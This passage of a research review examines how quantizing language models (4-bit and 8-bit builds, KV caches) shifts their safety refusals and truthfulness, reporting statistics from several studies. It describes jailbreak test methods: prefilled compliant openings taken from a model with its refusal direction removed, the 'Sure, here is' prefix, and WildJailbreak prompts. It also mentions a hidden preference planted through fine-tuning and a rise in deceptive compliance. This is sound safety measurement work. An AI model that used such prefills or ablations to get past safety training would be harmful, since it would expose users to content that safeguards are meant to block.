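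The number format matters as well as the bit count. In vLLM, a widely used server program, an 8-bit floating-point cache flipped 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals in one format (E5M2) and 7.1% in another (E4M3), compared with 0.2% for an evenly spaced 8-bit grid. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for the exponent, which sets the scale. E5M2 has only two bits for the digits and E4M3 has three, so both round more coarsely than one might expect from 8 bits.

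### Why a few large channels can cost refusals

Xu and colleagues trace the losses to the activation channels, the separate dimensions of each key and value vector. A few channels have a far wider range than the rest, so quantizing them all on one grid can remove almost all the detail from the narrow ones.

Suppose the widest channel spans 30 units, and a channel that helps the model recognise harmful requests spans 2. Four bits give 15 steps, so each step of the common grid is 2 units wide and the second channel's whole range fits inside one step. With a grid of its own, its step would be 0.13. Average squared error grows with the square of the step, so the share of the error that separate grids remove is

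1 − (mean of *R*ₛ²) / *R*²

where *R* is the range of the widest channel and *R*ₛ is the range of each channel that matters for refusal. Here it is 1 − 4/900, or 99.6%. If the refusal channel were itself one of the wide ones, spanning 28.5 units, separate grids would remove only about 10% of the error.

Rounding a layer in two ways can help show whether refusal depends mainly on narrow or wide channels, without first identifying which channels carry it. Xu and colleagues found the layer whose rounding flipped the most refusals, then rounded it once with a grid shared by all channels and once with a separate grid for each. In Mistral-7B, separate grids prevented 76.9% of the flips at that layer, which suggests that its refusal signal sits mostly in narrow channels. For Llama, Phi, Qwen and Yi models, the figure was between 30% and 70%. None of the examples in their classification falls below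 30%, so there is less support for refusal depending mainly on the widest channels than for it depending mainly on narrow ones.

The number of vulnerable layers also differs between models. Rounding the cache of the first layer alone to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding the worst layer flipped 23.5%, but 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% when rounded. Keeping one layer at full precision can preserve refusals in a model like Qwen2.5-7B but helps much less in one like Yi-1.5-9B.

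The explanation of why perplexity misses the damage is more speculative. Perplexity depends on the whole activation space, while refusal depends on a few directions in it. If those directions carry a fraction α of the average energy per dimension, their signal-to-noise ratio is α times that of the whole space. Xu and colleagues describe safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise, but they get this range by assuming that α lies between 0.01 and 0.001. The experiments with separate grids support the explanation more strongly, because they changed the rounding of particular channels and measured how many refusals returned.

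## An experiment that compares rounding error with random error

Audits so far have found that some 4-bit builds refuse less often than their originals, some refuse more often, and many hardly change. Kaya considers two explanations. Refusal may be so delicate that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model the same way, and the audits disagree because they tested different models. Or the direction may depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, so that two 4-bit builds of the same model can move in opposite directions. To test which is right, Kaya changed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns, and measured refusal again.

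Gong, Liu and colleagues had already made this comparison for general ability in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024). They replaced 8-bit rounding errors with artificial noise of the same total size and tested the models on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. These results show that even on an ordinary task, the size of an error doesn't determine its effect. In BLOOM models, the noise did about as much damage as rounding, but in LLaMA models it did much more. Noise concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance, while noise concentrated on large values did the least harm.

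### Three models and two tests

Kaya tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build uses the default settings of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. These settings apply round-to-nearest quantization to groups of 64 weights and use 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya ran the original models in the same program, which avoids the mismatch that weakens the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*.

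One test uses 562 harmful requests and supplies the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. These openings came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed, so every build of a model continued the same text. The test measures how readily a model keeps complying after such an opening. It isn't a realistic attack, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly.

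In the other test, the model starts its own reply to jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection modeled on real users' tactics. Kaya explored the effect on 200 prompts and then tested it on 400 others.

In both tests, the models used greedy decoding and stopped after 128 tokens, and Qwen2.5-14B judged whether each reply did what the request asked. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules in dated entries in a private repository before collecting the data for them. The entries are available on request, but they are weaker proof than a public registry would give.

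### Labels that change while the rate stays put

The 8-bit builds served as a null comparison, a change that should make no practical difference. With the opening supplied, they had churn of 3.0% to 10.1% but no significant shift. When Kaya reran two of the originals on 100 prompts, every reply was identical, so the software did not cause the churn. Greedy decoding is the likelier cause, because one swapped token early in a reply can change all the text after it.

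Other 8-bit builds behave the same way on ordinary questions. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces a family of models that answer by choosing among options, compared Q8_0 builds with their originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, although about 1,000 answers per model went from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Q8_0 changed 0.81% to 1.08% of answers, while merging a fine-tuned add-on into the 16-bit weights, a routine step that involves no quantization, changed 0.45% to 0.68%. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) found that an 8-bit copy of the very small Qwen3-0.6B gave a different answer to 5.0% of questions, while its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 49.5%.

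In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips. They counted answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy differed from the 16-bit model's by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only an 8-bit GPTQ scheme had few flips.

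The two kinds of flip nearly cancel out, even though a question with four options has three wrong answers, so random damage should spoil more answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its best and second-best options. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more easily. In Llama-2-70B with AWQ at 4 bits, 3.8% of the correct answers changed, compared with 9.5% of the incorrect ones. Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 of 1,000 questions right. About 23 right answers become wrong and 38 wrong answers change. If half of those 38 become right, the model loses 23 correct answers and gains 19, so accuracy falls by only 0.4 points even though 42 answers have flipped.

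Each reply is labeled as either a refusal or not, so label changes cancel out only if about as many replies switch from refusal to non-refusal as switch the other way. A test for a real shift has to compare these two counts.

### From 67 changed labels to a shift of 10 points

Llama-3.2-3B's replies to the 400 jailbreak prompts show how this works.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not |
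|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

The original complied with 180 prompts (45.0%) and the 4-bit build with 139 (34.75%). The shift depends on the difference between the two groups of changed labels, and churn on their sum:

shift = (13 − 54) / 400 = −10.25 percentage points

churn = (13 + 54) / 400 = 16.75%

If 4-bit rounding changed labels at random in both directions, the 67 changes should split about evenly, like 67 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number on each side is 33.5, with a standard deviation of √67 / 2, or about 4.1. The observed count of 54 is five standard deviations above that. McNemar's test, which makes this comparison exactly, gives a probability of less than one in two million for a split at least this uneven.

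In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded a one-billion-parameter reward model, which scores replies, to the 4-bit format NF4. Rounding reversed the model's choice of the better of two replies in 119 of 2,985 cases. Sixty of those reversals turned a right choice into a wrong one and 59 did the opposite, so accuracy barely changed.

Llama's 8-bit build showed no statistically detectable shift on the same jailbreak prompts (−1.3 points, 95% interval −3.8 to +1.0).

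### Three models, three different results

The table shows the shifts for the default 4-bit builds. In the first three columns, a positive number means the build complied more often with harmful or jailbreak requests. In the last two, it means the build refused harmless requests more often.

| Model | Opening supplied, judge | Opening supplied, human labels | Jailbreak prompts | XSTest, refusals | Harmless lookalikes, refusals |
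|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Of the responses whose label changed, 68 became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful, a difference that remains significant after correction for the three models tested. The increase was similar when only two tokens were supplied (6.8 points). It was smaller with the stock phrase "Sure, here is" (4.3 points) and not significant after correction. With that phrase on the jailbreak prompts, this model showed no increase, so the effect seems to require a strongly compliant opening and may also depend on the type of request.

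The size of this shift is uncertain. For two of the three models, kappa between the judge and the human labels fell below 0.60, the minimum Kaya had set in advance. Kaya therefore gives priority to the human labels in this test, but was the only labeller. The human-labelled sample held 400 pairs of replies, in random order and with the build behind each reply hidden. It included every pair on which the judge's two labels differed, plus, for each model, 25 random pairs in which the judge had labelled both replies harmful and 25 in which it had labelled both harmless.

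Among the 101 Qwen2.5-3B pairs in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, only the 4-bit reply was labelled harmful by hand in 34 and only the original's in 9. This supports the direction of the shift, but these pairs contribute just 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 points come from the 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label, which represent 461 prompts. Each pair that the judge had called harmless on both sides counts for almost 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so a net difference of five such pairs adds 14 points. The 95% interval is therefore wide, from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya had planned to label another 100 same-label pairs if agreement was low, but did not. The judge's estimate of 6.2 points is probably too low, given how much harm it missed. The shift was 11.0 points when measured with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe.

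The 14B judge was also a 4-bit build, from the same family as one of the tested models. Shewale and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that chose the better of two replies. Rounding it to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its choices, 94 for the worse and 96 for the better. If the 14B judge behaves similarly, rounding made its labels noisier without favouring either side. The same judge also labelled both builds in every comparison.

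The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift when the opening of its reply was supplied, but it complied much less often with jailbreak prompts, where it wrote the opening itself. It also wrote its own openings on SORRY-Bench, and there it complied 5.0 points less often. When Kaya started its replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop almost disappeared (−1.3). The 4-bit build therefore seems to differ much more in how it begins a reply than in how it continues one.

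The 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2% of 210, up from 9.5%). Its refusals of XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts hardly changed. Signal detection theory makes the first two changes comparable by converting each rate to a position on a normal curve. On that scale, compliance with jailbreaks fell by about 0.27 standard deviations and acceptance of the harmless lookalikes by about 0.28. One would expect equal shifts if the build had become more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak without getting better at telling which requests are harmful. The match is suggestive at best, because the lookalike result comes from only 22 changed labels in an unregistered comparison.

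Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either main test. Its compliance had risen by 10.0 points on the 200 exploratory jailbreak prompts, but it rose by only 3.8 points on the 400 new ones, which was not significant after correction. Exploratory results often shrink because researchers follow up the largest effects, which are partly due to chance. A small real effect may still exist. The 4-bit build's compliance on SORRY-Bench was also 3.8 points higher, with an interval that excludes zero, and its refusal rate on harmless lookalikes was 8.6 points lower.

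### Building other errors of the same size

For each weight matrix *W* that the 4-bit build rounds, the rounding error is *E* = *Ŵ* − *W*, where *Ŵ* is the matrix that the software recovers from the 4-bit codes. In the earlier example of four weights, rounding changed only one weight, from 0.12 to 0.10, so *E* is −0.02 for that weight and zero for the others. Kaya used *E* to make several altered 16-bit copies of the two models that had shifted.

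| Copy | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *W* | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Real 4-bit error, *W* + *E* | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Mirror, *W* − *E* | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Shuffled error | −0.32 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian error | −0.290 | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.460 |
| Half error, *W* + ½*E* | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Double error, *W* + 2*E* | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

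The mirrored copy reverses the sign of every error. A shuffled copy keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights in the group. A Gaussian copy replaces them with random numbers, scaled so that the squares of the errors add up to the same total. In the example, that total is 0.0004 for the real, mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian errors. The actual models have groups of 64, and Kaya scaled the Gaussian noise separately for each row of the matrix. Each model had one mirrored copy, three shuffled copies and three Gaussian copies.

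The copy with the real error, *W* + *E*, should behave like the 4-bit build, so Kaya used it to check the method. Adding the real error shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −10.7, close to the real builds' +6.2 and −10.3. A first run on 150 prompts had shown almost no shift for the Qwen copy, but that was too few prompts to be conclusive, so Kaya repeated the check on the full set.

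### The mirror reverses the shift

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

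If a model simply leaned one way whenever something disturbed its weights, the mirror would push it the same way as the real error. To measure how far it does, write *s*(*E*) for the shift that an error *E* causes. The shift has a part that reverses when the error reverses and a part that stays the same:

reversing part = [*s*(*E*) − *s*(−*E*)] / 2

constant part = [*s*(*E*) + *s*(−*E*)] / 2

For Qwen2.5-3B, the reversing part is +4.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 6.4) and the constant part is +1.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, they are −7.0 (95% interval −9.1 to −4.9) and −3.3. Neither mirror on its own differs significantly from the original, but the intervals for both reversing parts exclude zero. Most of each shift therefore depends on the sign of the errors, which a general lean can't explain.

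The six random copies also test the lean. A random error is as likely to raise refusal as to lower it, so over many copies the reversing parts should average out and leave only the constant part. The average changes in refusal were close to zero, even in Llama-3.2-3B, where the random copies' predictions were damaged more than the real build's, as measured by lost likelihood.

In the scaled copies, *W* + *aE*, the shift changes steadily as *a* goes from −1 to 2. For each unit increase in *a*, it rises by about 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and falls by about 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. Four separately built copies would be unlikely to follow such a steady trend by chance.

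The half-size error matters most for anyone who screens builds by perplexity. It made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant, over half the drop caused by the full-size error, but reduced the model's log-likelihood on harmless text by only 0.005 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-likelihood). That raises perplexity by 0.5%, which most people would ignore. The full-size error reduced log-likelihood by 0.038 nats per token, almost eight times as much.

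*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives a general reason for this mismatch. A small disturbance changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, but KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between two models' predictions, grows with the square of the disturbance. Halving the error should therefore halve its effect on decisions but cut the measured damage to about a quarter. Kaya's likelihood losses roughly fit this pattern. In Qwen2.5-3B, the half-size error caused 23% of the full loss, and doubling the error multiplied the loss by about six.

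### Is rounding error worse than random error?

Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific", which could be misread as meaning that rounding errors as a class cause larger shifts than random errors of the same size. The controls show only that the direction of each shift comes from the particular error in a build.

Six random copies are too few to settle whether rounding error affects these models differently from random error. The copies' shifts average out near zero, but individual copies moved Llama-3.2-3B by as much as −7.3 and +6.5 points. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, so the real build's shift is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is 2.8. If the real build were a seventh random draw, it would have the largest shift of the seven one time in seven. Kaya built controls for these two cases because their real builds had shifted, which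 weakens the evidence further. The published intervals for the difference between real and random errors (−12.3 to −5.9 for Llama) make it look much more certain, but they reflect uncertainty about the prompts, not about which random errors were drawn.

A small general tendency towards refusal also remains possible in Llama-3.2-3B. All three shuffled copies complied less often than the original, by 4.8 points on average, while all three Gaussian copies complied slightly or clearly more often. Shuffling keeps each group's exact set of errors, and therefore its average error. Gaussian noise keeps neither, and it spreads the error evenly across the groups in a row. Either property might push this model towards refusal. Finding out would take dozens of copies of each kind, which are easy to build but take time to run and judge.

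### Other 4-bit formats

If the direction depends on the particular error, different ways of rounding the same model to about 4 bits should give different results. The table gives the loss of likelihood in nats per token for every method except Q4_K_M, which ran in llama.cpp and was compared with the original model running in the same program.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, loss | Qwen2.5-3B, shift | Llama-3.2-3B, loss | Llama-3.2-3B, shift |
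|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | 9.335 | broken build | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced only Qwen2.5-3B's shift, and MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reproduced only Llama's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed Llama's labels on 46 prompts (11.5%). Of these, 28 moved towards compliance and 18 away from it, a split that chance could easily produce.

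The extra half bit per weight in Q4_K_M doesn't explain its good result. An mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B in groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight, and it shifted by +4.1 points. A build that kept some layers at 6 bits shifted by +8.0 points. Using more bits in these ways reduced the loss of likelihood but didn't remove the shift.

General damage explains the Qwen2.5-3B results poorly, because MXFP4 lost the most likelihood of the working builds but had no shift. The Llama-3.2-3B results are less clear, because the formats that lost more likelihood tended to have larger drops in compliance. However, the three artificial copies with Gaussian error all lost more likelihood than the default build, and none became less compliant, which is evidence against refusal and ability changing together. A test of reasoning or coding might still rank the builds better than likelihood does.

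The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B had a different fault. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, it failed to stop and went on to write the user's next message. No other build that Kaya tested did this. The fault persisted when the same rounded weights ran in a 16-bit format, so it came from the weights and not from the MXFP4 software. A build can therefore be unfit for use even if its refusal behavior has not changed.

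Kaya's results also don't reproduce the large losses that Kadadekar found with AWQ and GPTQ. Both audits tested builds of Llama-3.2-3B, but Kaya's AWQ build hardly shifted and the GPTQ build became less compliant. The audits used different prompts, calibration text and software, so their builds weren't equivalent even though they came from the same model.

A simple measure of similarity between errors does not predict the shift. The cosine between two errors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ's error has a typical cosine of 0.32 with the default build's, and its shift has the same sign. MXFP4's cosine is only 0.07, yet its shift also has the same sign and is larger. Kaya's measurements along the refusal direction did not reliably predict behaviour either.

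### Which prompts change, and which way

Some other studies seem to contradict the idea that each build has its own effect. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different 3- and 4-bit methods do the most damage to the same texts. Across 50 pairs of methods, their errors had an average correlation of 0.82. Khan and T tested whether disagreement between 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a model reveals wrong answers, and found that Gaussian noise of the same size worked about as well as rounding.

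These results concern which inputs are fragile, while Kaya's concern whether the responses to those inputs shift toward compliance or refusal. Both can hold if the original model determines which refusals are borderline, so that many different errors disturb the same prompts, and the particular error determines the direction in which more of them change.

Felicio found that, across a wide range of compressed and artificially disturbed models, the disturbance reduced the leading token's margin about as often as it increased it, with a median share of 50.4% among close decisions. No compression method stood out. Changed refusals may not cancel out in the same way, because these figures average over many kinds of token choices in mathematics, general knowledge and encyclopedia text, while a refusal test repeats essentially the same choice hundreds of times. If the model relies on shared internal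 features to make that choice, an error that weakens them will shift the responses to many prompts in the same direction.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found this kind of joint movement in a different behaviour. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by fine-tuning it on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to prefer pandas. Then they quantized it with two 4-bit methods whose errors differed in size by no more than 4%. HQQ strengthened the preference to about 1.3 times its original level, while NF4 weakened it to about 0.3 times. When they shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original level.

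That independent result supports Kaya's main claim. But when Masud and Shefa trained the same preference openly, with text that mentioned pandas, its strength varied only about a fifth as much under the same treatments. Developers train refusal openly too, so it may be steadier than the hidden preference.

### Small models and single replies

All three of Kaya's models have 3 to 4 billion parameters. Larger ones may shift less, because a shift can't exceed churn and churn tends to fall as models grow. In the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, NF4 changed 6.83% of decisions at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.21% at 8 billion. But Dutta and colleagues still found 3% to 8% flips in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 at 4 bits.

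The 128-token limit cut off many replies, including 85% of those from Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build with the opening supplied. To check whether this affected the results, Kaya tripled the limit on 150 prompts from each main test. Qwen2.5-3B's shift went from +4.0 to +6.0 points and Llama's stayed at −10.7, so the limit probably did not cause either shift.

Greedy decoding is a more serious restriction, because most people use chat models with some random sampling. Kaya used random sampling only in tests that supplied the opening of the reply. In those tests, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of labels, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%, so rounding added almost nothing to the ordinary variation. Qwen2.5-3B's labels did become somewhat less stable from run to run after rounding. The jailbreak test, where Llama's compliance fell by 10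 points, used one greedy reply per prompt, so the size of that drop at the temperatures people normally use is unknown.

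## Tests of truthfulness

Studies of quantized models use the word "truthfulness" for four different things. TruthfulQA measures whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. Other tests measure whether it can judge statements as true or false, or whether its answers stay faithful to a supplied document. A few check whether it stays truthful when the prompt encourages deception. A quantized model can lose one of these abilities and keep another. For instance, Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's TruthfulQA score stayed stable while its deceptive compliance rose.

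Most 4-bit models score close to their originals on the standard truthfulness tests. The clearest losses appear at 2 bits and in free-form text, and the models that lose the most truthfulness have often lost general ability too.

### TruthfulQA scores by bit width

Jin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models*, tested Alibaba's Qwen-Chat models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. They found that the 4-bit versions performed about as well as the originals on most benchmarks. Truthfulness dropped significantly with GPTQ at 2 bits, but this was part of a complete breakdown in which the models could no longer write coherent text. The 7B model's perplexity rose from 11.8 to 84,397, and its average accuracy on five tests, including TruthfulQA, fell from 57.1% to 16.5%.

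Another method, SpQR, did much better at 2 bits, with a perplexity of 13.8 and an average accuracy of 53.2%. However, SpQR keeps outlying weights at 16 bits, and these made up 11.3% of the 7B model at this setting. The model therefore averaged about 3.6 bits per weight (0.887 × 2 + 0.113 × 16), even before counting the scales, so the result is only weak evidence that truthfulness is preserved at an average of 2 bits per weight.

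Jin and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.789 between perplexity and single-answer accuracy on TruthfulQA, and recommended perplexity as a guide to how quantized models perform. They calculated the correlation over 3-bit and 4-bit builds of all three models together. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and higher accuracy, so model size could produce much of the correlation. The correlation doesn't show that a build whose perplexity rises after quantization also becomes less truthful.

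*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two 2-bit builds use AQLM with PV-tuning, a further training step. One has a single codebook with 16-bit indices, and the other has two codebooks with 8-bit indices. The last two columns of the table come from written answers.

| Build | Single-answer accuracy | MC2 | Truthful | Informative |
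|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 38.6% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 36.5% | 56.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36.3% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| AQLM, one codebook, 2 bits | 31.9% | 51.7% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| AQLM, two codebooks, 2 bits | 30.6% | 49.5% | 56.2% | 29.1% |

With 817 questions, the margin of error on a difference in single-answer accuracy is about 4.7 points if we treat the builds as separate samples. The 4-bit losses of just over 2 points are within that margin, and the 2-bit losses of 6.7 and 8.0 points are outside it. Llama-2-13B-Chat lost 0.5 points with AWQ and 2.7 with GPTQ. All four 4-bit builds lost a little accuracy, so a small real loss is plausible.

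These losses look small partly because the original scores were not far above chance. Guessing would answer roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions correctly, so the original Llama was only about 15 points above chance. The 2-bit builds lost around half of that advantage.

### Truthfulness against mathematics and programming

*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured TruthfulQA scores and general ability on the same builds. All the originals and builds ran in vLLM, which avoids the software mismatch in Kadadekar's audit. The builds used AWQ, GPTQ and a 4-bit method from the bitsandbytes library. The table shows the changes in percentage points for three models on TruthfulQA, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

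| Build | TruthfulQA, single answer | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, bitsandbytes | −1.2 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AWQ | −1.3 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ | −0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, bitsandbytes | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AWQ | −0.6 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPTQ | −2.0 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, bitsandbytes | +1.1 | −6.2 | −6.1 |
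| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, AWQ | within 1.1 | −14.0 | −28.1 |

None of these builds shows a loss of truthfulness that clearly exceeds its loss of ability. The 32B GPTQ build comes closest, but its two-point drop could easily be chance. The AWQ build of DeepSeek-V2-Lite shows the opposite pattern: it solved 22.6% of the programming problems, down from 50.6%, while its TruthfulQA score barely changed.

That stability is weak evidence of how truthful the AWQ build would be in use. The original scored only 35.3% on TruthfulQA, so the score had limited room to fall. Like SafetyBench, the test also compares only the probabilities of fixed answers, so it can miss damage to the answers a model writes itself.

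### When the model writes its own answer

Fu and colleagues also had the models write answers to the TruthfulQA questions. The prompt included six worked examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative.

The 2-bit build with one codebook lost 6.7 points on the single-answer test, but its written answers were truthful about as often as the original model's and informative much more often. The original declined or gave empty answers to most questions. Perhaps the 2-bit build less often followed the instruction to decline, which would raise its share of informative answers without any gain in knowledge.

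Fu and colleagues multiply the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, which makes the 2-bit build look better than the original (26.4% against 16.5%). The product equals the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the two properties are independent, which is unlikely because "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. Given the published percentages, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 27.5% for the original and from 3.9% to 44.2% for the 2-bit build, so either could have given more answers that were both.

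They also tested DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of different layers to favour factual answers. With DoLa, every quantized build of Llama-3.1-8B had an MC2 score between 64.0% and 65.9%. DoLa also raised the original model's score from 58.7% to 66.5%, so the quantized builds with DoLa scored higher than the original only when the original ran without it.

Other tests of free generation found larger losses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invent the names of software packages when writing shell commands. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4 bits, where smaller models became nearly unusable for the task. The study attributes this to weaker recall, which is a loss of ability rather than a new tendency to deceive. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) cites similar results for Llama-2-Chat, whose rate of hallucination (plausible but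 false statements) barely changed at 8 bits but rose noticeably at 4 bits.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. In a simulated telecom setting, a 4-bit build of Gemma4-31B hallucinated between 1.3 and 2.0 times as often as the 16-bit original, although its overall score stayed flat. The ratio did not grow as the conversation went on, which suggests that rounding makes each decision somewhat more likely to go wrong, rather than gradually weakening the model's ability to follow its instructions. The evidence comes from one benchmark with two domains.

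A multiple-choice question gives the model only one decision to get wrong, but a long answer involves many, so even a small extra risk per decision can matter. If a model has a 1% chance of making a false claim at each of 50 points in an answer, 39% of its answers will contain at least one. If quantization raises that chance to 1.5%, the share rises to 53%.

Quantization can also lower a model's confidence in the right answer without changing which answer ranks first. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) found in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* that 4-bit GPTQ reduced confidence in true labels, especially where the original model was already unsure. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites later work that recalibrated models after quantization, which suggests that the distortion is systematic. Lower confidence could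 explain some hidden damage, but the Llama-3.1 results above show no clear sign of it. At 4 bits, MC2, which counts the probability on all the true options, fell by about as much as single-answer accuracy.

### Judging statements as true or false

In the other main part of their study, Fu and colleagues asked models to label statements "True" or "False". The affirmative statements cover six topics, such as the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the meanings of Spanish words. Negated versions add "not", conjunctions join two statements with "and", and disjunctions join them with "or". The CommonClaim dataset adds 4,450 less tidy claims, which people had labelled according to common knowledge.

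The tests covered seven models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All seven had a 4-bit AWQ build, the four smallest also had a GPTQ build, and five had 2-bit AQLM builds. The table shows a selection of the accuracy results.

| Build | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" | CommonClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% | 77.0% |
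| AWQ, 4 bits | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% | 76.0% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| AQLM, one codebook, 2 bits | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| AQLM, two codebooks, 2 bits | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, original | 95.2% | 86.2% | 81.4% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| AQLM, two codebooks, 2 bits | 77.0% | 52.7% | 60.1% | 50.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% | 78.5% |
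| AWQ, 4 bits | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 41.6% | 70.4% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 95.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 55.4% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, original | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| AQLM, one codebook, 2 bits | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

All but one of the 4-bit builds scored within 4.6 points of the original model on affirmative, negated and "and" statements. The exception, the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, lost 18 points on "and" statements, while the GPTQ build of the same model barely changed. The AWQ build also scored 41.6% on "or" statements, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic error or replies that were neither "True" nor "False".

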